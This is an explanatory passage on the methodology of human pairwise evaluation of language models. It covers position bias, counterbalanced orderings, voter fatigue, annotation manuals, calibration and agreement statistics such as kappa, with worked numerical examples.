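The formula also has to describe the voters reasonably well. In the example where 80% of choices followed position, A won 98% of votes when first and 18% when second. Fitting a slot bonus to those results gives an estimated true preference of 77%, which is much closer to the actual 90% than the shuffled average of 58%. The estimate is still well short because the formula assumes that position affects every voter equally, but most voters here chose by position alone and the rest ignored it.

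A single bonus may not suit every model either. Going second might hurt a long answer more than a short one, if voters are tired of reading by then. Butler and Whelan describe a version that gives each competitor a separate strength for each slot. For 20 models, that means estimating 39 numbers instead of 20. They note that a single bonus often fits the data, but sometimes only because there are too few results to detect a difference. Bradley suggests a similar test for whether the bonus is the same for every pair. This matters when answers anchor each other, because opposite effects on different prompts could average out to a bonus near zero.

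*Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) documents a free software package that includes an order effect, called "home advantage", so analysts don't have to write their own code. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) extends the formulas.

When voters have seen each pair in both orders, discarding every pair on which they chose the same slot twice can exaggerate how strongly people prefer one model in general, because the remaining pairs are those with the clearest differences. Żatuchin recommends recording the position in every trial and including it in the analysis instead.

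### Three or more answers

Two answers can appear in only two orders, but four can appear in 24 and five in 120. Khan shuffled the full set of answers separately for each AI judge. With thousands of votes, a random order each time is enough to balance the positions, but with a small panel it may not be. If 12 people each rank four answers once in a random order, there is about a one in eight chance that at least one model never appears in the first slot.

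A Latin square prevents this. It is a grid in which every item appears once in each row and once in each column. For four answers, the simplest one shifts each row along by one place:

| Order | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | C | D | A |
| 3 | C | D | A | B |
| 4 | D | A | B | C |

If three of the 12 people see each order, every model appears in every slot three times. But which model follows which is badly unbalanced. A comes straight after D in three of the four orders, while B and C never do. If D gives a terrible answer that makes the next one look good, A gets nearly all the benefit.

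The statistician E. J. Williams solved this problem in 1949 with a special kind of Latin square:

| Order | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

In a Williams design, each answer appears once in every slot and comes straight after each of the others exactly once. Taste testers use these designs because one sample can affect the flavour of the next. Medical researchers use them in crossover trials, where each patient receives several treatments in turn and the effects of one may linger into the next. For language models, they are most useful when voters read or hear the answers in sequence. When all the answers are on the screen together, voters may not read them in slot order, so the design may not balance which answer is read after which.

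An even number of answers needs only that many orders, while an odd number generally needs twice as many, so five answers need ten orders. The number of voters should be a multiple of the number of orders, and anyone who drops out leaves one order a voter short. If the panel judges several prompts, each voter should move to a different order for each prompt, and different voters should start at different places in the list. Otherwise everyone sees the first prompt in the same order, and a model that happens to be good at that prompt will make its slot look better than it is.

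An evaluator can also estimate slot effects by giving each slot its own bonus, with one fixed at zero. The chance that a voter picks an answer as the best is then exp(strength + slot bonus) for that answer, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all answers on the screen.

Splitting the set into pairs avoids long screens, but four answers make six pairs, or 12 comparisons if voters see each pair in both orders. The sequence of pairs also needs planning. Organisers of round-robin tournaments have a similar problem, because a team may play worse just after facing the strongest opponent. *Some problems in paired comparisons and goodness of fit for logistic regression* (1997), a thesis, reviews schedules that arrange home and away games and even out these carry-over effects. Evaluators can use the same schedules by treating the answer shown first as the home team.

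## Fatigue and the length of a session

Fatigue makes voters less careful or less consistent as a session goes on. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Voters have more varied work and can set their own pace, so their attention may last longer, but they have to read and weigh two texts for each vote.

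### What else changes during a session

A bored voter is still able to judge well but no longer wants to. Boredom and tiredness look the same in a record of votes, but a tired voter needs rest, while a change of topic may be enough for a bored one.

Practice also changes how people vote, so we can't tell from shorter times alone whether a voter is tired. Someone who took two minutes over the first comparison and one minute over the twentieth may have stopped reading properly, or may have learned where answers of this kind usually go wrong.

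A voter's standards can rise while their attention stays the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* tracked 1.26 million blind Arena votes comparing unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month, and it rose among returning voters too. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed at about two-thirds, whereas it should have drifted towards half if voters had become less attentive.

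Those changes took months, so they are weak evidence about a single afternoon. But rising standards can look like fatigue in a win rate. Suppose the stronger model gets 67% of the votes that pick a winner, and the analyst counts every other vote as half a win for each side. If the share of votes that pick a winner falls from 64% to 50%, the model's win rate falls from 60.9% to 58.5%, even though voters can tell the answers apart as well as before.

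Some voters are careless from the start, and breaks won't improve their votes. Zhao and colleagues call these votes "apathetic" and point out that they are hard to detect, because a random vote looks just like an honest vote between two answers of similar quality.

### Shortcuts

To save effort, tired voters may skim and miss a mistake in the last paragraph. They may also treat length as a sign of effort, keep clicking the same slot, or call a tie to avoid deciding.

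These shortcuts affect a win rate in different ways. Suppose careful voters prefer A to B 70% of the time, and voters take a shortcut on 30% of comparisons.

| What voters do on 30% of comparisons | A's win rate |
|---|---|
| Guess | 64% |
| Always choose left, with the slots shuffled | 64% |
| Call a tie, which the analyst counts as half a win | 64% |
| Call a tie, which the analyst drops | 70% |
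| Choose the longer answer, when A's is longer in 80% of pairs | 73% |
| Choose the longer answer, when B's is longer in 80% of pairs | 55% |

Choosing by length is the most harmful of these because it can favour one model. An evaluator can check for it by comparing how often the longer answer wins early and late in a session.

On a public arena, writing prompts and waiting for answers may tire voters too. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), an experiment with a search tool for live events, describes a "prompting fatigue" that comes from these activities. People who spent a larger share of their session on them were more likely to choose one of the top ten events on display. Nobody seems to have looked for the same pattern in arena votes.

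### The careful-vote model

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe an annotator who judges each comparison carefully with probability η (the Greek letter eta) and otherwise flips a coin. These guesses dilute a preference in the same way as choices that follow position when the slots are balanced. If careful voters choose A with probability p, then

observed win rate = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

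Guessing therefore multiplies A's margin above 50% by η. When p is 70%, the margin is 20 points. For a fresh voter with an η of 0.95, it shrinks to 19 points, giving a win rate of 69%. If η falls to 0.70, the margin is 14 points and the win rate is 64%.

On the scale that arenas use, A's lead drops from about 139 points to 100. For an 80% chance of detecting the preference, an evaluator also needs more votes, about 98 when the preference is 64% compared with about 52 when it is 69%.

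Liu and colleagues use a single η for each annotator. We can model fatigue by letting η fall during the session. If it falls steadily from 0.95 to 0.70, its average is 0.825 and A's win rate over the whole session is 66.5%.

Within one comparison, this kind of fatigue can't make the weaker answer the favourite, because the same tired voter reads both answers and the guesses split evenly between them.

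Fatigue can distort a ranking when voters always judge one model late. Suppose A and C are equally good, and careful voters prefer each of them to B 70% of the time. If voters compare A with B while fresh and C with B while tired, A wins 69% and C wins 64%, so C looks about 39 Elo points weaker. Being judged late can also help a model. If careful voters preferred each of them to B only 30% of the time, A would win 31% and C would win 36%.

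### Evidence from preference votes

There is little direct evidence on how preference votes change during a session. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of stories. At the median time of 5.2 minutes a pair, 60 pairs would take over five hours, though not necessarily in one sitting. The researchers plotted each person's times in sequence to look for fatigue. They also recalculated the overall win rate with each annotator removed in turn, and kept one unusually fast annotator whose votes did not skew it. This check measures how much one person affects the average, but it would not detect a decline shared by all seven.

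Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, reports how fast quality declined among fifteen professional annotators working in three groups of five. One group chose between two answers, another used a five-point scale, and the third moved sliders to show how much they supported and opposed each answer. Quality fell by 0.08 an hour in the first group, 0.06 in the second and 0.03 in the third.

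These rates come without a margin of error, and with five people in each group, one or two who tire easily could explain the difference between the methods. The effect of a 0.08 loss on a win rate is also unclear, because "quality" could mean agreement with colleagues, agreement with an expert, or something else. The slider group was also the fastest, at 38 seconds an example against 45 for the simple choice, which is surprising because the slider requires more input.

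In other studies, people judge the same pair again. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers that a chatbot had written with and without access to their personal details. Ten of them came back three days later and repeated a total of 75 judgements without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better", but with so few judgements the gap could be due to chance.

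Participants could also answer "about the same", so the other 32% may include changes to a tie as well as reversals. The 68% has a margin of error of at least 10 points. Du's simple-choice group gave the same answers at a similar rate, 73%, after a week.

Self-agreement of this kind measures inconsistency. It says nothing about fatigue unless the researchers compare judgements from early and late in a session, since a fresh voter may also change their mind about a close pair. Liu and colleagues' formula for repeated items makes the problem clear:

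chance of agreement = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

δ (delta) measures how changeable a voter's preferences are when they judge carefully, from 0 for someone who always gives the same verdict to 1 for someone whose verdicts are unrelated. Ignoring ties, 68% agreement gives η(1 − δ) = 0.36. The voters could have judged every pair carefully but had changeable tastes (η = 1, δ = 0.64), or they could have had fixed tastes but guessed on 64% of pairs (η = 0.36, δ = 0).

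Comparing early and late repeats avoids this problem. If δ stays at 0.2 while η falls from 0.95 to 0.70, agreement is 88% on early pairs and 78% on late ones. Subtracting 50 points from each leaves 38 and 28, and their ratio equals the ratio of 0.95 to 0.70, whatever the value of δ. To collect the repeats, the evaluator could invite voters back on another day and show each pair in the same part of the session as before. Detecting a difference of this size would take about 220 repeats of each kind, or ten of each from 22 people.

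Fatigue is probably a bigger problem for closed panels than for public arenas. The Arena data behind *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* contain about 1.8 million blind votes from 492,000 network addresses, an average of fewer than four votes each over 15 months. But the most active 1% cast 22% of the votes between unchanged models, so some visitors may have had long sessions.

### Learning or fatigue in related tasks

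Annotators who check or label texts provide more detailed records, although they aren't choosing between two models' answers. For *WarBias* (Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk, 2026), 34 volunteers reviewed AI-written sentences about stereotypes of veterans and displaced people. They swiped cards in an app to accept or reject each sentence.

| Position in the session | Cards rejected | Median time per card |
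|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 31.3% | 44.0 seconds |
| 6–10 | 24.5% | 28.2 seconds |
| 11–20 | 28.7% | 28.3 seconds |
| 21–50 | 9.6% | 19.9 seconds |
| 51 and later | 6.9% | 17.4 seconds |

The decline in rejections looks like fatigue, but part of it reflects who stayed longest, since the six annotators with 40 or more reviews rejected fewer cards overall. That difference can't be the whole explanation, because each of the six also rejected fewer cards after their 20th than before it. The app also served disputed cards first, so later cards may have had fewer faults.

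Some cards contained a deliberate error, and volunteers caught it 80% of the time. A fall in this catch rate during the session would be much stronger evidence of fatigue than a fall in rejections. But there were only 109 reviews of such cards, so the estimate for each part of a session would be very rough.

Annotators' speed can also be a misleading guide to the quality of their labels. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in seven batches over roughly ten weeks. Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It held steady between the first two batches, when the students sped up most, and fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth, after their speed had levelled off.

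The students also gave the same label several times in a row more often in later batches, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as a sign that they were labelling without paying attention. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. But the same overall mix of labels in random order would give an average run of about 1.6, so the later runs aren't far from what careful labelling could produce. Deadlines and exams coincided with the later batches and could also explain the fall in agreement.

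*In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found that crowdworkers judging whether statements were true spent much longer on the first statements than on the last, and attributed this to learning. The workers also ran fewer searches as they went on, and the study lists fatigue, boredom and learning as possible reasons. The drop in searches could mean that workers had learned to search well or that they had stopped checking.

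Survey researchers can separate the effect of a question's position from the effect of the question itself by varying the order. In a web survey published in 2009, Mirta Galesic and Michael Bosnjak placed blocks of questions in a random order for each person. People answered the later blocks faster, wrote less, and gave more uniform answers. Because the order was random, harder or duller questions at the end can't explain this. Evaluators can use the same design for votes by giving each voter the pairs in a different order, then comparing agreement on the same pair when it comes early and when it comes late.

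Researchers who study repeated choices, for example between travel routes, add a multiplier to the strengths in a formula like Bradley-Terry:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

They then estimate λ (lambda) separately for each position in the sequence. If λ rises, people are choosing more consistently, which suggests learning. If it falls, fatigue is more likely. In 2012 Stephane Hess, David Hensher and Andrew Daly found no clear downward trend in several datasets. This is only mild reassurance for votes on chatbot answers, because long answers take more effort to compare than short descriptions of routes.

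A lower λ means the voter still reads but judges less precisely, while a lower η means the voter sometimes guesses instead of judging. For a true preference of 70%, a λ of 0.68 and an η of 0.70 both give a win rate of 64%. For a preference of 95%, the win rate is 88% with that λ and 81.5% with that η. Guessing is therefore easiest to detect in pairs with an obvious winner.

### Which remedies reduce fatigue

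Short batches limit how tired a voter can get. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) cut the workload to six comparisons per assignment after small trials. They kept 3,516 judgements from 599 people, or about six each. In *Command A*, annotators averaged about 12 comparisons each, if every comparison got one vote. Neither paper compared short batches with long ones, so the best length is unknown. In very short batches, voters spend more of the session getting used to the task. A few uncounted practice comparisons can help.

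Limiting how much evaluators read in a session is more useful than limiting the number of comparisons. If a pair of 600-word answers takes five minutes to read, 12 such pairs take an hour, while 12 pairs of 100-word answers take ten minutes. Capping the length of the answers also reduces fatigue, but it changes what the comparison measures, because a model that is good at thorough explanations may lose its advantage if it has to stop at 100 words. Showing fewer pairs per session when the answers are long avoids this problem.

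Breaks should help tired voters recover, but these studies don't measure by how much. Yang and colleagues let annotators take breaks as needed during 200 comparisons, which relies on annotators noticing their own fatigue. Makovska and colleagues' app suggested a break every 25 cards, but rejections still fell. An evaluator could randomly assign half the voters to a compulsory break and compare their later votes with the other half's.

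Shuffling the comparisons spreads fatigue evenly across models, on average, but doesn't reduce it. In the earlier example, A and C would both have an average η of 0.825 and win 66.5% of the time against B. This removes the false gap between them but leaves both below the true 70%. *WarBias* gave all annotators the same order in the first round and varied it in the second. *LLMAdBench* shuffled the comparisons for each annotator and never showed the same advertised product twice in a row, which may also have reduced boredom.

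Repeated items and questions with known answers mainly detect carelessness. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses known-answer questions with the same model, in which an annotator either answers carefully or guesses. Liu and colleagues prefer repeats for preference votes, because an annotator who disagrees with an expert may have different tastes. They estimate that an expert would need to inspect 100 to 500 votes per annotator on three of the four datasets they examined. Repeats need no expert, but they use up votes and lengthen the session, so adding too many could cause the fatigue they are meant to detect.

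An attention check can also be easier than the vote. *LLMAdBench* asked annotators which answer placed its advert earlier and had them submit the advert's text, then replaced judgements that failed the check with new ones. An annotator could pass by finding the advert and ignoring everything else.

Time checks are best used only to catch impossibly fast votes. Nobody can read two 300-word answers in ten seconds, but a voter who takes one minute instead of two may just be practised. Tamber and colleagues removed only clearly rushed cases, while the *WarBias* app showed a warning to anyone who answered in under three seconds. If a voter starts rushing or failing checks late in a session, the software can end the session and give the remaining comparisons to someone else.

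## What an annotation manual does

Evaluators use an annotation manual to define "better" for annotators and to explain what to do when two answers are equally good, equally bad or impossible to judge. Visitors to a public arena usually vote without a manual.

### The parts of a manual

The question annotators are asked matters most, because it determines what an analyst can conclude from a vote. "Which answer would you rather receive?" and "Which answer is more accurate?" can have different winners for the same pair. Boubdir and colleagues asked for an overall preference but told annotators to consider whether the answer did the task, its grammar, its coherence and how natural it sounded.

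Criteria often conflict, so they need an order of priority. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators put correctness first and considered length, fluency, politeness and formatting only when two answers were otherwise equal. They could also see the correct answer, so they didn't have to look it up.

An annotation manual needs a rule for ties because people differ in how readily they call one. When Zhao and colleagues had experts compare Chinese paintings, one expert never called a tie and another called one in 25.7% of comparisons. Experts who called more ties also agreed less with the group.

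An annotation manual needs separate rules for two good answers and two bad ones. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026), experts compared models trained to follow a framework of Islamic ethics. They chose "Tie" only when both answers were good and "Both Fail" when neither was adequate. In one comparison, 19.8% of judgements were ties and 14.4% were double failures. If one button had covered both cases, about a third of the judgements would have looked like ties.

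Worked examples show annotators how to apply the rules, and borderline cases are often the most useful. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), a study of creative ideas, used example answers that were useful but clichéd, vivid but off-task, or unusual but vague. Annotators could practise judging three qualities separately instead of rewarding whichever answer seemed better overall.

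Annotators also need to know when to look something up. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) had people judge pairs that the project had already labelled and checked. When one answer was objectively better, people without AI tools matched the checked label 81% of the time, and people working with an AI that could verify facts matched it 87% of the time. On subjective pairs the figures were 76% and 77%. Checking therefore seems to help on objective pairs but hardly at all on subjective ones.

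Some items shouldn't get a vote, such as a request to summarise a missing attachment, and others need special handling. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese-language preferences, had fixed procedures for garbled text, illogical answers and misinformation, and its annotators highlighted the faulty passage.

### Two published manuals

OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, are an early example. Contractors compared several answers to each prompt and judged how helpful, truthful and harmless they were. A helpful answer addressed the question the user meant to ask and didn't assume, for instance, that "football" meant the American game. A truthful answer corrected false premises, so if a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, it had to point out that she hadn't.

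For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness. But contractors could prefer a slightly less truthful or less harmless answer if it was much more helpful and the stakes were low, which excluded tasks like medical or legal advice. If two answers were about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, contractors ranked the one more likely to harm the user lower, or marked a tie if they couldn't tell which one that was. In borderline cases, they asked themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

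Those were the rules for OpenAI's final evaluations. When contractors produced the training data, OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness first, so it trained and tested the model on different definitions of a better answer.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a more recent manual, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, to collect the more than 40,000 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference* from over 6,400 annotators. It covers many more cases than OpenAI's instructions, starting with which tasks to skip: those that contain personal data, need more than 2,000 words, depend on events after July 2024, or require something the models can't do, such as opening a web page.

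They also skip requests for unsafe content and for medical, legal or financial advice. OpenAI's contractors had to consider possible harm when voting. NVIDIA's ranking criteria don't include harm, so a model could win most of NVIDIA's comparisons and still give dangerous medical advice.

Annotators may check facts with a search engine but not with a chatbot. They score each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, then say which is better and by how much. Overall helpfulness counts most, followed by correctness and clarity. Length and complexity normally matter only when everything else is equal.

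A worked example shows annotators how to weigh errors. A user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, which Spain won in Berlin on 14 July. One answer names Spain but gets the date and city wrong. The other gets the date and city right but names England. Annotators should prefer the first answer despite its two errors, because the user asked who won.

NVIDIA's annotators can choose "neither response is valid" for two very poor answers, but they have no tie button. Under the manual's rules, they should slightly prefer the shorter answer if the two seem equal. On a leaderboard, that rule would favor models that write shorter answers. Suppose the answers seem equal in 30 of 100 pairs, and model X wrote the shorter one in 24 of them. X gets 24 wins from those pairs instead of the 15 it would get if each tie counted as half a win, so its win rate rises by 9 percentage points.

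### One pair, three votes

Suppose someone is baking bread for the first time in a cold kitchen, and the dough hasn't risen after an hour. Answer A is "Wait longer. Cold slows yeast." Answer B gives the same explanation in a friendlier tone and suggests moving the bowl to a switched-off oven with the light on and waiting until the dough has doubled in size. But it calls yeast a bacterium, when yeast is a fungus.

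The table shows how an annotator who notices the error would vote under three instructions. The last column replaces the slip about yeast with a serious mistake, advice to let the dough rise in a 100°C oven, which would kill the yeast.

| Instruction | B calls yeast a bacterium | B recommends a 100°C oven |
|---|---|---|
| Put correctness first, and use tone and detail only to separate equally correct answers | A | A |
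| Prefer a much more helpful answer if its error is slight and the stakes are low | B | A |
| Judge only whether the main advice is right | Tie | A |

The error about yeast doesn't affect the bread, so the vote depends on how heavily annotators are told to penalise a harmless error. Annotators following OpenAI's exception for low-stakes tasks would favour B. NVIDIA's annotators probably would too, because they weigh the effect of an error and mark down answers that omit important information. In the hot oven case, annotators would favour A under all three instructions.

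If small errors are common, the instruction given to annotators can change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model is correct but curt and the other is pleasant but slightly careless. They split 80 of 100 prompts evenly, and the other 20 resemble the bread question. The curt model's win rate is 60% if annotators put correctness first, 40% if they allow slight errors, and 50% if they judge only the main advice. Switching from the first instruction to the second moves the curt model from about 70 points ahead on the arena scale to about 70 points behind, with the same answers.

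An annotator who thinks yeast is a bacterium will probably choose an otherwise better answer that makes the same mistake, even when told to put correctness first, because a manual can't make people notice errors they don't recognise.

### Guided judgement or free preference

Some projects give annotators little instruction, to learn what people prefer. Others need all annotators to apply the same standard. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first approach descriptive and the second prescriptive, and argues that a project should choose one openly.

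Free preference suits evaluators who don't know in advance what users value. Itzhak and colleagues surveyed 51 AI users, most of them technical, about how they judge answers when they try out models themselves. Correctness was the most common criterion, chosen by 92%, but 59% also chose clarity and 41% chose how well the answer fitted their way of working. A manual that covered only correctness would leave out the other two criteria.

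People can also share the same criteria but weigh them differently. Itzhak and colleagues tested this by having AI judges compare answers to coding problems on behalf of different imaginary users. In one comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, on the same original prompts, one model's win rate was 1% when the judge stood in for an intermediate programmer and 91% when it stood in for an advanced one. Real programmers may differ much less, but an average over both groups would not show what either group prefers.

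But free preference needs many voters. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion on a single item takes dozens or even hundreds of people. Free preference also makes annotators' mistakes hard to identify. If two annotators disagree about the bread answers, one may have missed the error or just prefer the friendlier answer.

When annotators follow a manual, their disagreements are easier to interpret, because either someone misapplied the rules or the rules have a gap. A manual also suits a company that has already decided what its model should do. The standard is written down, so outsiders can criticise it. But whoever writes the manual chooses whose values to apply, and may leave out a minority's values. No manual covers every case, so annotators still have to use their own judgement.

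Röttger and colleagues randomly split 60 people into three groups of 20 to test how guidance affects agreement. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. People who gave their personal view agreed 73.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.20, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The group with detailed guidelines agreed 93.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. The third group was told to apply criteria for hate speech but got only a short definition, and agreed no more than the people giving personal views, at 72.5% and a kappa of 0.15.

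A short definition may therefore be the worst of the three options, because annotators fall back on their own views while the evaluator may think they are applying a common standard. However, the labels here were yes-or-no judgments of single posts, and detailed guidelines may help less when people compare two long answers. In the study of Islamic ethics, the three assessors had turned the framework into guidelines themselves, yet their kappa on which answer was better was only 0.142.

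### How instructions and format change the labels

Worked examples can teach annotators habits that nobody intended. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 benchmarks for which crowdworkers wrote questions after seeing some examples. On average, about 73% of the examples in a benchmark's instructions followed the same short word pattern, and so did about 61% of the workers' questions. In one set about how long events last, every example contained "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions.

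To test whether the pattern just reflects what such questions normally look like, Parmar and colleagues collected new questions for two of the benchmarks, some from workers who saw samples and some from workers who didn't. The main pattern was much less common when workers saw no samples, which is good evidence that the samples caused at least part of it.

Choosing between answers is a different task from writing questions, so the effect may differ in size. But if the longer answer wins in all five worked examples, annotators may conclude that longer is better. Adding more examples might not help, since some of the projects with the strongest copying already had many. Parmar and colleagues recommend varying the examples, for instance by giving each annotator a different random selection from a large pool.

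The criteria in a manual may also affect what annotators pay attention to. For programming tasks, NVIDIA's annotators had an extra instruction to check whether the code had enough comments. Their written reasons mentioned length or detail in 38.0% of cases, compared with 31.3% for general tasks. Wang and colleagues think the instruction is the likely cause, although annotators may also mention length or detail more often for code without being told to check comments.

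Annotators who follow the same manual can vote differently when different companies train them. Scale AI's annotators, who judged NVIDIA's general, science and coding tasks, mostly called one answer clearly better. Annotators from the translation company Translated, who judged the tasks in other languages, more often chose "slightly better". The companies' training may explain the difference, but the tasks in other languages may also have been easier, so the answers differed less in quality.

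In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same 33 computer science students judge the same answers in two formats, scoring them one at a time and comparing them in pairs. They deliberately gave the students only general instructions, with no definition of quality. Two students judged each of the 720 pairs.

Students agreed with each other to a similar degree whether they gave scores (kappa 0.48) or made direct comparisons (kappa 0.43). But when Dsouza and Kovatchev worked out a preference from each student's two scores, it matched that student's direct choice only 60% of the time. That is about as often as two different students agreed when comparing the same pair (59%).

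Only about a quarter of the pairs that annotators disagreed about most in one format were also among the most disputed in the other. An evaluator who discards "ambiguous" pairs may therefore lose pairs that are ambiguous only in the format used.

### Training and calibration

In a calibration round, annotators judge the same practice items separately, then discuss where their judgments differ. For *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two raters scored ten practice answers and discussed any scores that differed by two points or more. This ungraded round was meant to find where the raters understood the instructions differently.

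Calibration can also reveal problems with the manual. Tamber and colleagues ran three trials with five annotators each before their main study of privacy. They then simplified the instructions, set a minimum length for written reasons, and added a warning for contradictory answers.

Other projects use practice items to screen annotators. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a study of AI tutors, annotators read the guidelines and studied one clearly safe, one clearly unsafe and one borderline example for each type of risk. They then labelled 15 or 30 practice items, depending on the task, and discussed their disagreements. To continue, they had to match at least 80% of the reference labels.

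A 15-item test with a pass mark of 12 is a rough filter. An annotator who matches the reference labels 70% of the time in the long run has about a 30% chance of passing, while one who matches them 85% of the time has about an 18% chance of failing. With 30 items and the same 80% pass mark, the 70% annotator's chance of passing falls to about 16%.

Agreement often improves with practice. Annotators for *RoboJudge* (2026) scored AI-generated robot videos on a scale of 1 to 5 in four training rounds of 100 videos each, and reviewers gave them feedback on their disagreements. The share of exact matches between annotators went from 32.8% to 39.0%, 38.3% and 52.9%, and the share within one point rose from 76.2% to 92.1%. No group practised without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from familiarity with the scale.

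### Why higher agreement isn't proof of better judgement

Calibration can improve agreement by correcting misunderstandings, but it can also teach everyone the same mistake. If a trainer insists that the longer answer is always better, annotators who obey will agree perfectly. Hiring can have a similar effect. OpenAI selected its InstructGPT contractors partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers, using 75% agreement as a loose threshold. This probably removed careless applicants and may also have removed careful ones whose tastes differed from the researchers'.

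Filtering out disputed comparisons increases agreement without changing anyone's judgement. When Dsouza and Kovatchev dropped the roughly 13% of comparisons with the widest disagreement, kappa rose from 0.43 to 0.72. NVIDIA reports a kappa of 0.89 after keeping the three most similar votes on each pair and removing pairs where even those three differed widely. The kappa for two of its annotators picked at random would be lower.

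Kappa also depends on how common each label is. The formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Tamber and colleagues asked annotators whether each answer left out relevant information. Annotators said yes for 16.5% of answers, so two people answering at random at that rate would agree 0.165² + 0.835², or about 72%, of the time. Actual agreement was 75.8%, which gives a kappa of only 0.12. Annotators agreed at a similar rate, 78.4%, on whether an answer leaked private information, but yes and no were closer to equally common for that question, so kappa was higher, at 0.56.

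Annotators can agree on which model is better overall even when they often disagree on individual pairs. In the study of Islamic ethics, all three experts favoured the specially trained models over the ordinary one overall, though they often disagreed about particular prompts. Kappa can be 0 even when two annotators both clearly prefer model X. If each chooses X in 78% of comparisons but their choices are otherwise unrelated, they agree 66% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance.

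Agreement also falls when the models are similar. The experts' kappa was 0.183 when they compared the ordinary model with one trained on expert-written answers, but 0.036 when they compared the expert-trained model with another that had also learned from expert preferences. The same people used the same rules both times, so the drop probably reflects answers that were closer in quality more than worse judgement.

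When a manual gives detailed rules, low agreement between annotators is a reason to look for mistakes or gaps, but when it asks for free preference, low agreement may only show that tastes differ. Finding out whether annotators are right requires an outside check, such as verified answers.

### How often researchers publish their instructions

Readers often can't tell what annotators were supposed to do. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) started with 9,172 papers from major computational linguistics conferences between 2023 and 2025. They used keyword searches and AI screening to identify 1,891 that seemed to study longer generated text and use human evaluation. They then sampled 356 of these from 2024 and 2025, checked them by hand, and found that 284 qualified.

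Mei and colleagues checked 284 papers for 20 pieces of information about the human evaluation, such as what people judged, who they were, how many there were, what they earned and how often they agreed. Only about half the papers included the annotators' guidelines. The median paper reported 7 of the 20 items, five papers reported more than 13, and none reported all of them. Some items don't apply to every study, but they expected most papers to report 15 or 16.

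Of the papers, 98% named the qualities that people judged, such as helpfulness or coherence. But without the guidelines, a reader can't know whether "helpfulness" would favour the curt bread answer or the friendly one. Among papers with more than one annotator, only 51% reported agreement between annotators. Of all the papers, 22% described steps to ensure the quality of the judgements, such as training or a pilot study.

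These figures may make the field's reporting look better than it is, because a paper got credit for any information, even a single sentence of instructions. They are also approximate, since the three assistants who coded papers matched the lead researchers on 81% of yes-or-no questions after three weeks of training, with a kappa of 0.51. Only about a fifth of the papers used side-by-side comparisons, so the figures for those papers alone could differ.

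### What instructions can't fix

Annotators can't follow an instruction to ignore position if they don't notice it affecting their votes. On coding tasks, NVIDIA's annotators favoured the first answer by an average of 0.13 points on a scale from −3 to 3, despite having a detailed manual. With 8,857 comparisons, that is about six times the standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. However, Wang and colleagues note that stronger models may have appeared first more often.

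Instructions can't make a familiar style unfamiliar either, though they can tell annotators that "A" and "B" don't stand for the same models throughout.

A longer manual can make annotators more tired. An annotator who follows NVIDIA's manual writes 50 to 250 words about each answer and another 10 to 50 about the choice, or 110 to 550 words per comparison. That leaves less time and energy for reading, and tired annotators may skip the most demanding steps, such as checking facts.

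## How a voting platform is built

Even with a good manual, annotators depend on software to hide the models' names and shuffle the answers. The software has to carry out several steps in the right order, and a mistake at any step can reveal a name or make one model always appear in the same position.

### From collecting answers to revealing names

The evaluator first collects the answers. Each model should get the same prompt, the same files and similar limits on length and tools, because otherwise the vote compares the settings as well as the models. Equal settings can be hard to arrange. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had professionals compare work by AI models with work by people. It ran Claude through its user interface so that Claude could use a new file-creation feature, and it gave OpenAI's models web search and a tool for running code. Each model could use its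 best tools, but the professionals were then comparing whole products.

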